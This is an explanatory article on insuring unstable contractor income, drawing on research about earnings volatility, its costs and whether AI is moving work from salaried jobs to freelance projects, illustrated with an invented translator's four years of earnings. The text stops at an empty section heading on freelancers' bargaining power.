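# Social insurance for unstable income: how to protect workers whose pay varies as AI changes how work is organised

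## How does insuring unstable income differ from insuring a lost job?

Social insurance is a public or publicly required scheme in which many workers or their employers pay into a shared fund, which pays out when a defined risk occurs. Old-age pensions, sickness pay and unemployment insurance are examples. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* explains that most of the workforce usually has to take part, because otherwise the fund is too small to support those drawing on it.

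Unemployment insurance covers the loss of a job, but many people's income rises and falls over months or years whether or not they lose a job. Economists call this income volatility. It is normal for contractors, such as freelance translators and designers, who sell work to clients without being their employees. Monroe (2026) observes in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that forecasts of AI-driven layoffs have drawn new attention to unemployment insurance. But AI might also change work without any layoffs, if firms start paying for work by the project instead of by the year. Workers who lost out from that change would still have clients and some income, but they could not claim unemployment insurance.

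### One employer, one separation, one search

Unemployment insurance in the United States is broadly typical. Workers qualify if they lost a job through no fault of their own, earned enough over roughly the previous year, and are actively looking for another job. The lost job is the trigger, meaning the event or measured change that entitles a person to a payment. The benefit is a share of past pay, and that share is called the replacement rate. At a rate of 50 percent, someone who earned $56,000 a year gets about $2,330 a month. In most states, payments last at most 26 weeks.

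The employer matters at almost every step of insuring a lost job. It pays the payroll tax that funds the benefit, its records show what the worker earned, and it can confirm the layoff. According to a 2017 brief from the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, states also base each firm's tax rate on past claims by workers it laid off. This gives the firm a reason to dispute false claims. It is also clear when a claim ends, because payments stop when the worker starts a new job.

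Most of the machinery for insuring a lost job depends on there being an employer. Monroe writes that freelancers typically fall outside the state schemes because traditional employers fund those schemes through payroll taxes, and freelancers tend not to have such an employer. A freelancer also has no single day on which the work ended, and is routinely "actively looking for work" even while employed on a project.

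### Ana's four years

Ana is an invented translator whose figures will serve for every comparison that follows. She leaves a job paying 56,000 a year and goes freelance. Over the next four years she earns 48,000, 52,000, 30,000 and 44,000. Year three looks like this:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 |

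She remains a translator throughout those four years and is never laid off. Yet her income falls by 42 percent between years two and three, and she earns nothing in four months of year three. Her income that year averages 2,500 a month, but she earns that amount only in August.

The Aspen Institute contrasts two patterns of income volatility. Irregular work schedules produce frequent, modest swings, while job loss produces one large, sudden drop followed by a slow, sometimes incomplete recovery. Ana's income has features of both. It swings often, but a month at zero is a large drop, and in year four she still earns 8,000 less than in year two.

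A translation agency pays its salaried staff through quiet months, so a salary is itself a kind of insurance provided by the firm. The political scientist Jacob Hacker has argued that American employers and governments spent a generation handing risks of this sort back to households, a process he named "The Great Risk Shift". In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Hacker pointed to the shrinking reach of unemployment insurance and to employers who replaced pensions promising a fixed payment with accounts that leave the investment risk to the worker. Hacker also reported a steep rise in the volatility of family incomes. Whether or not that rise is measured correctly, moving a worker from payroll to contract fits his argument, because the firm stops paying for the quiet months. A contractor may get a higher rate or more freedom in exchange, but whether that is enough depends on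 how bad the quiet months are.

### How a contractor loses income

Gaps between projects are the most visible risk. Ana's May and June without income could be such a gap, if one project ended in April and the next began to pay in July. A fall in hours is harder to see because the client still sends work, but perhaps ten hours a week instead of thirty. Some American states pay partial unemployment benefits to employees whose hours have fallen severely. The employer can certify that cut, but no one certifies that a client has ordered less work.

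Late payment is a different problem because the money is not lost. If Ana translated a manual in February and the client paid in April, she received nothing in February only because the client paid late. She needs credit, or a client who pays on time. An insurance payment for February would in effect pay her twice for the same work.

Sickness stops a contractor's income just as a lack of clients does, but sickness is much easier to insure because a doctor can confirm it.

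Income can also drop because of a lasting fall in the rates clients pay. Suppose a translator charges 0.12 a word and delivers 400,000 words a year, earning 48,000. Clients then start sending machine-translated drafts for correction and offer 0.08 a word. The same volume now brings in 32,000, and the translator would have to deliver 600,000 words to earn 48,000 again. The translator has not lost a job and may be working more than before.

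A month with no income looks the same on a bank statement whether the worker was between jobs, was waiting for a client to pay or had the flu. A scheme that pays out when monthly income is low therefore covers all three, even if its designers didn't intend it to. A scheme that pays out only for months with no income doesn't help workers who are still earning but at lower rates.

### Losses that reverse and losses that last

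A transitory shock is a change in income that soon reverses, such as an empty month between projects. A persistent shock is a change that lasts, such as the fall from 0.12 to 0.08. Someone who loses 14,000 once can, ignoring interest, rebuild it by saving 2,000 a year for seven years, or can borrow the money and repay it at the same pace. But someone whose income drops by 6,000 a year for twenty years loses 120,000, and few people earning 50,000 could save that much. Borrowing makes the problem worse because the repayments come out of the lower income. Only money from other people or a change in what the person does for a living helps with a lasting loss.

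In *Consumption Inequality and Partial Insurance*, Blundell, Pistaferri and Preston found little evidence that temporary income shocks affected American households' spending, except among households with little wealth. A contractor with little saved is therefore likely to cut spending in a month without work, even if work soon returns. Permanent shocks did affect spending, but only in part. Kaplan and Violante (2010), in *How Much Consumption Insurance Beyond Self-Insurance?*, cite Blundell and colleagues' estimate that households insure about 36 percent of a permanent earnings shock, so a lasting loss of 100 in earnings reduces spending by roughly 64. That is more protection than Kaplan and Violante could generate in a standard model where people rely on their own saving. Blundell and colleagues' evidence suggests that taxes, benefits and extra work by family members help to explain it.

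Low, Meghir and Pistaferri (2010), in *Wage Risk and Employment Risk over the Life Cycle*, modelled American working lives with two main kinds of risk: losing a job, and lasting changes in earning power that follow a person from job to job. To compare them, they reduced each risk in turn by enough to lower the variance of income growth by 5 percent. People in the model valued the cut in earning-power risk more, because someone who loses a job eventually finds another. When the typical lasting shock was made 50 percent larger, the output of better-educated workers fell by under 4 percent, but those workers would have given up about 19 percent of their consumption to avoid the change. Unemployment insurance in the model doesn't insure against persistent shocks, and people valued it less than Food Stamps, a benefit for low-income households that partly makes up for low earning power.

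The model describes employees' wages, so it applies to freelance rates only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because when the going rate for translation falls, a translator who changes clients still faces the lower rate.

Ana's third year seems to contain both a temporary shock and a lasting one. She earns 30,000, which is 20,000 less than her average of 50,000 over the first two years. In year four, 14,000 of that comes back and 6,000 does not, though one more year could change the split. In December of year three, neither Ana nor a benefits office can know how much of the loss will last, and a scheme has to pay, lend or refuse before anyone finds out. Comparing her income with its own recent average does not solve this problem, because the average falls along with the income. Ana's average over years one to three is 43,333, so her 44,000 in year four would not count as a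 loss.

### When the insured person controls the evidence

Low and colleagues note that there is almost no formal insurance against a fall in a person's own earning power, except for major health shocks. One reason they give is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to do less to avoid or end the insured loss. If a scheme replaces 60 percent of any shortfall in Ana's income, a dull job that pays 1,000 in a bad month leaves her only 400 better off, so she may turn it down.

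Adverse selection is the tendency of people with high risks to join a voluntary scheme while people with low risks stay out. For example, a translator who hears that her largest client is closing is more likely to sign up than a colleague with a three-year contract. Suppose that 20 translators in a group of 100 each expect to lose 10,000 next year and the other 80 each expect to lose 1,000. Full cover for everyone costs 280,000, or 2,800 each. The 80 would be paying 2,800 to cover an expected loss of 1,000, and if they leave, the price for the remaining 20 rises to 10,000 each. The OECD's *The Future of Social Protection* warns that a voluntary scheme can fall into this spiral of rising premiums and falling coverage unless nearly everyone joins, which may require public subsidies.

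Outsiders can check less about a contractor's loss of income than about an employee's loss of a job, though employees can also shirk a job search or see a layoff coming. The OECD's *Benefit Reforms for Inclusive Societies in the United States* points out that without an employer to confirm a layoff, it is hard to tell whether a loss of income comes from lack of effort or from circumstances, and that efforts to rebuild a business are harder to monitor than a job search. Ana sets her own hours, so her record for an empty September would look the same whether nobody called or she took the month off. She also knows how much work she has booked for the coming months, and an insurer pricing her cover does not.

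Ana also supplies the income record. In the United States, employers report wages to the tax authority and withhold tax from them, and taxpayers report those wages with 99 percent accuracy, according to Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. For income that third parties report little or not at all, the net misreporting rate is about 55 percent. That category includes some farmers and landlords as well as sole traders, and the estimates draw on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, so the rate doesn't measure how honest freelancers are today. But the broader pattern is well supported. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also finds that accuracy closely follows third-party reporting, and cites a tax authority estimate that sole proprietors underreport about $80 billion in tax a year. Even an honest contractor can choose when to send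 an invoice. If Ana bills her November work in January, she can make a decent month qualify for a payout without making a false statement.

How often people act on these opportunities is less certain than the theory suggests. *Identifying Selection in Social Insurance* (Ejrnæs and Hochguertel, 2026) uses register data from the 1980s and 1990s to measure selection in Denmark, where workers choose whether to join an unemployment insurance fund. A 1992 reform led many people to join because long membership gave access to early retirement, a reason unrelated to unemployment. People who joined for other reasons had an unemployment risk already about two percentage points higher before they enrolled. The difference grew by another one and a half points afterwards, because some had foreseen more unemployment or were likely to put in less effort once they had cover. Together these differences explain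 about two-thirds of the gap in unemployment between insured and uninsured people.

Evidence on Finnish business owners is more reassuring. *Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection in the Social Insurance Market for Entrepreneurs* (Benzarti, Harju and colleagues, 2026) studies a 2011 reform that let people owning 30 to 50 percent of a firm choose their level of social insurance. These owners cut their contributions by 16 percent on average relative to owners under a strict mandate, and their claims barely changed. Owners in general also did not raise their cover ahead of sickness, parental leave or retirement. This counts against the common suspicion that self-employed people will exploit any cover they get. But Ana's empty September is a harder case than sickness, parental leave or retirement. Outsiders can verify a birth, a retirement or a medical review, every owner had a compulsory minimum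 of cover, and the study left out unemployment benefits.

Some people object in principle to insuring unstable income from self-employment, because they think running a business does and should involve risk. The OECD replies that not all self-employment is equally entrepreneurial. It says many contractors have little capital and depend on one or very few clients, so their work looks more like employment without an employee's protections.

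The main families of designs go after different parts of the problem:

- Extended unemployment insurance brings contractors into the existing scheme and looks for a substitute for the layoff.
- Income-drop insurance pays when a self-employed person's income falls below a set share of its past average.
- Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the gap between a displaced worker's old pay and lower new pay.
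- Income smoothing moves money from good months or years to bad ones through saving, borrowing or the timing of payments.
- Tax changes either simplify what a contractor owes or work it out on income averaged over several periods.
- Portable benefits stay with the worker when clients or employers change.
- Compulsory platform contributions make the companies behind delivery and ride-hailing apps help pay for their workers' protection.

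## How unstable are earnings, and what does the instability cost?

Insuring unstable income is worthwhile only if the instability does harm. Most research is poorly suited to showing whether it does, because it compares one year's income with the next and misses changes within the year. In annual data, a translator who earns 2,500 every month looks the same as Ana in year three, when she had four months without income.

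The best monthly figures are for employees. *Earnings Instability* (Ganong, Noel and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of American records. The first, from a payroll company, covers hours, hourly rates and bonuses from 2010 to 2023 at a random sample of almost 20,000 firms, most of them small. The second, from Chase, a large bank, covers customers' wage deposits and spending.

The researchers looked only at pay within a continuing job. They dropped the first and last month of each job, and averaged pay per paycheck so that a month with an extra payday would not look like a raise. This method leaves out job changes, but in JPMorganChase's *Paychecks, Paydays, and the Online Platform Economy*, an earlier analysis of bank data, people who stayed in the same job accounted for 86 percent of month-to-month changes in labour income.

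Even with these exclusions, pay changed in about three quarters of months. Hourly workers, who make up 60 percent of the US workforce, had far less stable pay than salaried workers:

| | Hourly workers | Salaried workers |
|---|---|---|
| Months in which pay changed | 92% | 35% |
| Median monthly change, up or down | 9% | 0% |
| Smallest change in the most volatile quarter of months | 21% | 6% |
| Months in which the change exceeded the usual checking account balance | 26% | 13% |

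For an hourly worker who usually earns 2,500 a month, pay typically changes by 225 from one month to the next, and in one month out of four it changes by at least 525. The hourly rate hardly ever falls, and almost all the variation comes from hours. Salaried workers' pay changes less often, and mostly upwards, because of bonuses and commissions.

Hourly workers' pay falls about as often as it rises, but the changes fade quickly. An estimated 57 percent of a change remains after a month. At that rate, about 19 percent remains after three months and practically nothing after a year, which is why annual data miss these changes. Though short-lived, they affect people with little savings. The median monthly change was 11 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of the sample, compared with zero in the highest-paid quarter.

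The US Financial Diaries, an earlier, smaller study, tracked 235 low- and moderate-income households for a year and also found large monthly swings in income. Brookings' *Low-income workers experience by far the most earnings and work hours instability* notes that these households came from only four areas and did not represent the country. The payroll and bank records show that the pattern is much more widespread.

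### Who causes the swings?

Varying hours would do little harm if workers chose them, but none of the reasons for doing so that Ganong and colleagues tested seems to explain most of the variation in pay. Full-time hourly workers take about six and a half days of unpaid leave a year, and adding those hours back lowers their median monthly pay change only from 6 to 5 percent. Seasonal patterns explain at most 13 percent of the variation in hourly workers' pay changes. Men's and women's pay is about equally volatile, whether or not they have children, so childcare doesn't seem to be the main reason.

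Employers matter much more. From what they describe as a rough calculation, Ganong and colleagues conclude that about half of a typical worker's volatility comes from swings in the firm's total hours. They assume that when the total falls, the workers who lost hours absorbed the fall in proportion to their losses. Suppose the monthly hours of a café's three workers change by −9, −3 and +4, so the total falls by 8. Under this rule, the fall in the total accounts for 6 of the first worker's lost hours and 2 of the second's. Had the total stayed the same, the changes would have been −3, −1 and +4. In firms with at least 20 hourly workers, removing the swings in total hours this way cut the median worker's volatility from 8.4 to 3.5 percent.

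Their second method doesn't need that assumption. They followed hourly workers who changed firms. If a cashier's pay typically changes by 5 percent a month at one shop and 12 percent at the next, the cashier's own habits probably don't explain the difference, because they would be much the same at both shops. Moving from the most stable tenth of firms to a firm in the middle raised the typical monthly change in pay from 4.6 to 11.8 percent. That 7.2-point difference is about 60 percent of the monthly change a typical hourly worker experiences.

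The comparison would mislead if people changed firms because they had begun to want irregular hours. This is less likely because volatility jumped when they moved and had not been rising beforehand. The researchers think, however, that workers themselves cause many of the most extreme changes, for instance by going from full-time to part-time.

### Do people spend less steadily, or quit?

*Earnings instability* (2025), a JPMorganChase Institute summary for general readers, reports that workers whose typical monthly pay change is 10 percentage points larger also have spending changes that are 2.3 points larger. But spending can also affect pay, as when someone takes extra shifts to pay for a car repair.

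To rule this out, the researchers replaced each worker's own volatility with the average at their firm, because one person's broken car doesn't change everyone else's hours. When they compared the same people before and after changing firms, the effect fell to 1.5 points. Among people who stayed while their firm became more or less volatile, it was 1.2 points. The true effect is therefore probably between half and two thirds of the published headline figure. The link was stronger for people with low bank balances and close to zero for salaried workers, as one would expect if the problem is running short of cash in lean months.

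Volatile pay also makes people leave their jobs. An hourly worker with typical volatility is 38 percent more likely to leave in a given month than one with steady pay. The researchers converted this effect into an equivalent raise, using earlier research that suggests a 1 percent higher wage reduces departures by about 3 percent. Returning departures to the steady-pay rate would mean cutting them by about 28 percent, which would take a raise of roughly 9 percent. Other versions of the calculation give up to 11 percent. If departures respond twice as strongly to wages, the required raise is half as large.

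Bad management could explain the link between volatile pay and departures, because a bad manager might both keep changing schedules and drive people out. Comparing hourly workers with salaried colleagues helps test this, because both groups have the same managers but salaried workers have much steadier pay. A firm's pay volatility raised departures among hourly workers almost three times as much as among salaried ones. But people may quit because they hate unpredictable hours, whatever happens to their income, and insurance that topped up pay in slow months would not make their hours predictable.

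### What the Lucas formula counts

The lower end of the researchers' estimate comes from spending. They used an approximation from the economist Robert Lucas:

cost as a share of consumption ≈ ½ × risk aversion × variance of consumption

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far spending usually differs from its average. Risk aversion measures how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain helps, and economists often set it at 2. The cost is half of risk aversion times variance, so with a standard deviation of 20 percent it is ½ × 2 × 0.2², or 4 percent.

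A simple case gives the same answer. Someone spends 80 in half of all months and 120 in the other half, for an average of 100. With a risk aversion of 2, this person would be just as happy with a steady 96, and so would give up 4 percent of average spending to avoid the swings. If the swings were half as large, the person would give up only 1 percent, because the formula squares the standard deviation.

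Ana's monthly income in year three has a standard deviation of about 85 percent of its average. If just under a quarter of that variation reached her spending, as in the simple comparison of hourly workers, her spending would have a standard deviation of 20 percent of its average. She would then give up 100 of her 2,500 a month, or 4 percent, to spend the same amount every month. With no savings and no credit, far more of the variation would reach her spending, and she would give up much more to avoid it.

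For the typical hourly worker, Ganong and colleagues put the variance of income at 0.05, a standard deviation of about 22 percent. If 24 percent of this reached spending and nothing else made spending vary, the formula would give a cost of only 0.3 percent. Yet their estimate from comparing workers at different firms is 7.3 percent. The gap arises because spending already varies a great deal for other reasons, such as repairs, medical bills and holidays. Their full calculation is:

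½ × risk aversion × (b²s² + 2bsk)

Here *b* is the share of pay volatility that reaches spending, *s* is the standard deviation of pay, and *k* is the standard deviation that spending would have if pay were steady. The published results imply that *k* is about 67 percent. Unstable pay adds roughly 5 points to that, and because the formula squares the total, those 5 points raise the cost far more than they would alone. The lower effects found by following the same people over time give costs of 4.6 and 3.8 percent of income. Combined with the estimates from quitting, they produce the headline range of 4 to 11 percent of income, which is how much a typical hourly worker would give up for pay as stable as a typical salaried worker's.

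The spending estimate holds only if large monthly swings in spending cause hardship, and many don't. Paying a yearly insurance premium in March, for example, raises that month's spending without causing hardship. The researchers accept that people may mind monthly swings less than quarterly ones, but find similar effects on quarterly spending. The National Bureau of Economic Research's abstract for Ganong and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the willingness to pay. The evidence that unstable pay disrupts spending and makes people quit is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its cost.

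The formula also leaves out costs that would raise its estimate. It assumes people can cut spending a little at a time, but a tenant who pays 800 of a 1,000 rent may face a late fee or eviction. It ignores borrowing limits and the cost of credit, so a worker who keeps spending steady with an expensive loan appears to have lost nothing. And it counts a cut in restaurant meals the same as a cut in groceries. Equitable Growth's *Consumption volatility across the U.S. income distribution is highest among low-income workers* reports that some of the most essential kinds of spending vary most among lower-income workers.

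Access to cash strongly affects how much households cut spending when their income falls. In *Wealth, Race, and Consumption Smoothing of Typical Income Shocks*, Ganong, Jones and colleagues (2023) found that Black households cut spending 50 percent more than white households after a similar loss of income. Differences in liquid wealth (money people can get at quickly) accounted for nearly all of that gap. This finding supports the use of savings buffers, at least against losses that soon reverse.

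### Sharing income at home

A second earner is another buffer against unstable pay. *Monthly Earnings Volatility and Household Pooling* (Andresen, Kostøl and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly pay records for the whole of Norway. Within a job, pay stayed the same in more than a quarter of months, but changed by at least 23 percent in another quarter. Including second jobs and periods out of work made earnings more volatile. Adding up the earnings of everyone in a household reduced volatility by 12 to 35 percent.

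The researchers concluded that most of that reduction comes from simple pooling, because two people's bad months don't usually coincide. They examined what happened when people lost jobs and when couples formed, to check how much of the reduction came instead from people with unstable pay choosing partners with stable pay, or from one partner working more when the other loses income.

If pooling reduced swings in spending by as much as it reduces swings in earnings, a standard deviation of 20 percent would fall to between 13 and 17.6 percent, and the Lucas cost would fall from 4 percent to between 1.7 and 3.1 percent. The benefit is substantial, but most of the risk remains, and people who live alone gain nothing from pooling.

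Ganong and colleagues found almost no pooling in the American bank data. Volatility was nearly the same whether they added up all the jobs in a household or looked at each job separately. One possible reason is that Chase's data leave out the wages of a partner who banks elsewhere, whereas the Norwegian records cover everyone. The Norwegian figure is probably the better guide to how much couples share risk, though Norwegian jobs and households differ from American ones.

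If Ana had a partner earning a steady 2,500 a month, she would gain more than the average Norwegian does. The swings in her income would equal about 42 percent of the couple's average income, instead of 85 percent of her own. Two translators who depend on the same agencies would gain much less from pooling their incomes.

### What is known about contractors

There is less evidence on contractors. The Federal Reserve's *Income and Expenses*, based on its 2025 survey of American households, reports that income varied from month to month for 58 percent of self-employed adults and 28 percent of people working for someone else. About 22 percent of the self-employed had struggled to pay bills because their income varied, compared with 10 percent of employees. The self-employed tended to have lower incomes, but they were still more likely to report hardship after the Federal Reserve took income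 into account.

Among people whose income varied, roughly 38 percent of the self-employed and 36 percent of employees had trouble with bills, which suggests that varying income is about as hard on employees as on the self-employed. Self-employed people report more hardship overall mainly because more of them have unstable incomes. Most people with varying income in both groups said they had managed to pay their bills, although some may have borrowed or gone without to do so.

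Freelancers and platform workers are only some of the self-employed, who also include shopkeepers and farmers. In May 2026, the credit bureau Experian surveyed 503 contractors and freelancers who are paid by the project or task. More than 80 percent reported at least some unpredictability in their income, which is consistent with the Federal Reserve's result. But the sample is small, and "at least some" could include minor swings, so the survey adds little on how bad the swings are.

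Neither survey separates variation people chose from variation clients or platforms imposed. Employees can sometimes name a cause. CEPR's *Addressing Income Volatility Would Help Millions of Workers* cites an earlier Federal Reserve report in which about 42 percent of people with varying incomes blamed irregular work schedules and 15 percent blamed unemployment.

Trouble paying bills suggests that a drop in income was unwelcome, but it doesn't identify the cause. A freelancer may turn down work in July and still be short in August. Researchers could borrow the method that worked for employees and check what happened to others who depended on the same client. If every freelancer at Ana's main agency lost work in September, she probably didn't choose her empty month. Researchers could also ask freelancers in advance what they expect to earn, which could show which drops came as a surprise.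 *Subjective Earnings and Employment Dynamics* (Arellano, Attanasio and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach, estimating earnings risk from Americans' expectations about future earnings and job offers.

Until such evidence exists, the range of 4 to 11 percent is a poor guide to what contractors would pay for stability. Their earnings probably vary more than those of hourly employees, which would make stability worth more to them. But some chose contract work for its freedom and knew their income would vary. People whose firm moves them from salaries to contracts, perhaps because AI has changed how it organises work, did not choose this and may value stability more.

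### Why wage risk and employment risk need different insurance

A government also cannot tell which losses to insure from volatility alone. The model that Low and colleagues built assumes that everyone with a job works 500 hours a quarter, so it leaves out monthly swings in hours. But in the model, workers fear a lasting fall in earning power more than the loss of a job. For the same small reduction in the variance of income growth, better-educated workers would give up 3.5 percent of their consumption if it came from steadier earning power, and 0.5 percent if it came from rarer job losses. For less-educated workers, the figures were 4.1 and 0.7 percent.

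Two risks that look equally large in income statistics can therefore differ in cost by a factor of five to seven. One reason is that the wage loss after a layoff shrinks quickly. Better-educated workers return to work at wages 20 percent below their old ones on average, but after a year the gap is 9 percent. For less-educated workers, the gap narrows from 14 to 6 percent.

A benefit that lasts a few months suits that kind of loss. But a translator whose rate had fallen to 0.08 a word would still earn that rate when the payments stopped. Cover for wage risk has to depend on what people earn and continue for as long as their earnings stay low, or help them move into better-paid work.

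Food Stamps do the first of these. To measure their value, Low and colleagues modelled a 1 percent increase in social insurance spending and calculated how much consumption people would give up for it. The money was worth 0.25 to 0.30 percent of consumption, depending on education, when spent on Food Stamps, 0.19 to 0.24 percent when spent on unemployment insurance, and 0.08 to 0.15 percent when used to cut taxes. So unemployment insurance is still worth having in the model.

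Food Stamps have a modest lead, and the model makes them look better than they are by assuming that everyone who is eligible claims them and that savings never disqualify anyone. They also help only people whose earnings have fallen below the poverty line. Ana would get nothing from either programme in year four, because she has not lost a job and earns 44,000.

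## Is AI moving work from jobs to projects?

If AI is turning salaried jobs into contract work, more people will face unstable income that unemployment insurance does not cover. This argument combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that more people are working for themselves, that their income is less stable as a result, and that AI is the cause.

### How AI could push work out of firms, or make outside help unnecessary

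The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because buying everything on the market is costly. A publisher with a staff editor doesn't have to find an editor, agree a fee and check references for every book. When technology makes those dealings cheaper, firms can buy more from outsiders. French firms that got broadband in the 2000s spent more on outsourcing and employed a narrower range of occupations, according to research that the economics newsletter Noahpinion cites in *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*

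AI might have a similar effect in a different way. In *AI and the American Workforce* (2026), testimony to the US Senate, the labour economist Liya Palagashvili argues that AI tools can do research, drafting, coding and design that people once needed colleagues for. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2026), Palagashvili gives the example of a consultant who used to rely on junior staff for slides, editing and research. With AI tools doing that work, the consultant can leave the firm and still sell a finished report.

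Suppose a market report takes 40 hours of a consultant's own work and 30 hours of help from colleagues. A consultant working alone would need 70 hours and would probably lose the contract to a firm. If AI tools cut the 30 hours to 5, the consultant could deliver the report alone in 45.

But the client can buy the same tools. If one of its managers can now produce an acceptable report in two days, the client needs neither the consultant nor the consulting firm. So AI could enable more people to sell a service while reducing the number of clients who want to buy it.

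AI could also make outsiders harder to trust. Noahpinion points out that fraudsters can use AI to invent a supplier, complete with a website and reviews. A firm that can't easily tell a real bookkeeper from a fake one has a reason to keep bookkeeping in-house. The newsletter forecasts an economy with a great many one-person businesses and a few enormous employers.

### Are more people working alone?

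AI is probably moving work from jobs to projects in the United States. Palagashvili compared sectors where many firms use AI with sectors where few do, counting applications for the tax number that Americans need before they can hire staff or set up a limited company. Palagashvili excluded applications that the Census Bureau flagged as likely to lead to hiring. A second comparison used a monthly household survey to count solo self-employment, meaning self-employment without paid employees.

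| | AI-exposed group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Applications without signs of hiring, early 2024 to early 2026 | +26.8% | −0.4% |
| Solo self-employment by sector, since 2024 | +7.9% | −2.1% |
| Solo self-employment by occupation, 2022–23 average to 2025 | +20% | about 0% |

The exposed sectors were professional services, information, education, and finance and insurance, and the comparison sectors were construction and wholesale trade. For occupations, Palagashvili compared the ten most exposed on a standard index, including accountants and economists, with the ten least exposed, including roofers and cement masons.

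Over the same two years, applications that did look likely to lead to hiring fell by 6.4 percent in the exposed sectors. A general boom in new companies would not produce this pattern.

The applications are weaker evidence about livelihoods than the survey is. Some people apply for a number and never trade, others apply for a sideline while keeping their job, and many freelancers never apply. The applications also count new starts, while the survey counts everyone currently working alone, so a large rise in applications should produce a smaller rise in the survey count. Both sources show a rise, which is the best reason to believe the trend is real. Palagashvili favours portable benefits, for which ten states have passed voluntary frameworks, but the figures come from public data that others can check.

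It is much less clear how many people this involves. Among management analysts, the occupation closest to consulting, the share working solo rose from 5.6 percent in 2022–23 to 7.0 percent in early 2026. When Steven Davis, the economist who conducted the Hoover Institution interview, asked whether the growth had noticeably raised self-employment across the economy, Palagashvili had no estimate. There are also no signs of a mass exit from payrolls. Palagashvili cites a survey in which about 95 percent of firms using AI reported no change in total employment.

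Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) similarly reports that applications from one-person firms have risen more than 20 percent since early 2025, while those from likely employers have stayed largely flat. Nasdaq's researchers used the same Census data, so this is not independent confirmation. They also found that nearly half the growth came from industries with high AI use, so slightly more than half came from other industries.

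Data from Product Hunt, a website where people launch new software, gives better support for the idea that one person can now do a team's work. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) studied 160,143 launches. Between 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 2025, solo launches grew nearly 90 percent more than team launches. The solo share rose most in categories that teams used to dominate, such as business software and finance, as one would expect if AI were substituting for teammates.

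Launching a product does not mean earning a living from it, though. Kim and colleagues found that much of the growth came from short-lived projects whose makers released no update within a year. Teams' share of the highest-ranked launches also grew.

### What else could explain the rise?

The timing fits AI fairly well. Applications in Palagashvili's two groups of sectors had moved roughly together since 2015, including during the post-pandemic boom in new businesses, and diverged only in 2024. But Palagashvili calls the results descriptive and says they cannot show that AI caused the split or rule out other shocks to particular sectors. A one-line summary of the underlying paper on the Mercatus Center's *Liya Palagashvili* page omits that caution and states that AI "is increasing independent work".

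One problem is the comparison group. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that occupations more exposed to AI may also differ from others in their exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. Wholesalers sell a lot of imported goods, and American builders employ many immigrants. If tariffs and immigration policy discouraged people from starting businesses in those two sectors, the gap would widen even if AI had no effect. Those policies can't explain why applications in the exposed sectors rose by more than a quarter, but they make the comparison a poor guide to how much of that rise is due to AI.

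Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Davis pointed out that the sectors most exposed to AI are often the ones where working from home spread fastest. A firm that has learned to manage remote staff can manage a contractor in the same way. Palagashvili agreed, and suggested that AI may be a second shock on top of remote work.

Weak hiring could also push people into working alone. Job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and Brookings cites researchers who think rising interest rates explain that timing better than AI does. Palagashvili recalled students who could not find jobs and decided to start something of their own. The household survey records a graduate in that position the same way as a consultant who left a good job to work alone.

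Older causes seem less likely to explain the split. Noahpinion notes that one-person businesses have been growing since 2008, helped by tax deductions and by insurance marketplaces that made it easier to buy health cover without an employer. Those changes apply to builders as well as consultants, and they began long before 2024.

### Are firms buying less freelance work?

Firms seem to be spending less on contractors, at least on online marketplaces. If they were moving work from employees to contractors, that spending should be rising.

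*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Stevens's employer, Ramp, which provides businesses with cards and software for paying bills. It compares firms' spending on seven online labour marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, with their spending on two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of firms' spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

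Stevens found that total spending on the marketplaces had also begun to shrink by the third quarter of 2024. The falling share alone didn't establish this, because the share can also fall when a growing firm spends more on everything else.

To test whether AI was responsible, Stevens used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change. Stevens sorted firms by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, on the theory that heavy users had the most to gain from AI. The method treats the change among light users as what would have happened anyway and attributes any additional change among heavy users to AI. After ChatGPT's release, the heaviest users cut their marketplace share by about 15 percentage points more than the lightest users and raised the share they spent on AI by 0.8 points more.

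Stevens calculated from these changes that the heaviest users spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every $1 they cut from marketplaces, while the next group down spent an extra $0.30. These estimates differ by a factor of ten, so they do not establish how cheaply AI replaces freelancers. They also exclude the staff time and engineering that using AI requires.

The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT, and there is some evidence that they would not have. Relative to other firms, the heaviest users spent significantly more on marketplaces in the last quarter of 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so their spending may have been falling before ChatGPT came out. Stevens acknowledges this problem, called a pre-trend, but replies that the later drop was much larger and lasted.

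The sample is also a problem because it includes only firms that bought from marketplaces in both of the first two quarters of 2022. A shop that hired freelancers that spring to build a website would have stopped paying them once the site was finished, with or without AI. Firms that started using freelancers in 2024 are missing, so nothing offsets such departures. Comparing heavy and light users doesn't solve this, because heavy users' spending can fall further. But if finished projects were the whole explanation, total marketplace spending should have started shrinking well before 2024.

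Some of the missing work may also have moved off the marketplaces. A client who finds Ana on Upwork and later pays her by bank transfer has left the marketplace but still has a freelance translator. Stevens's evidence is therefore stronger for a decline in marketplaces than for a decline in contract work, and it doesn't show how much of either decline was caused by AI.

### What happens to freelancers' bargaining power?

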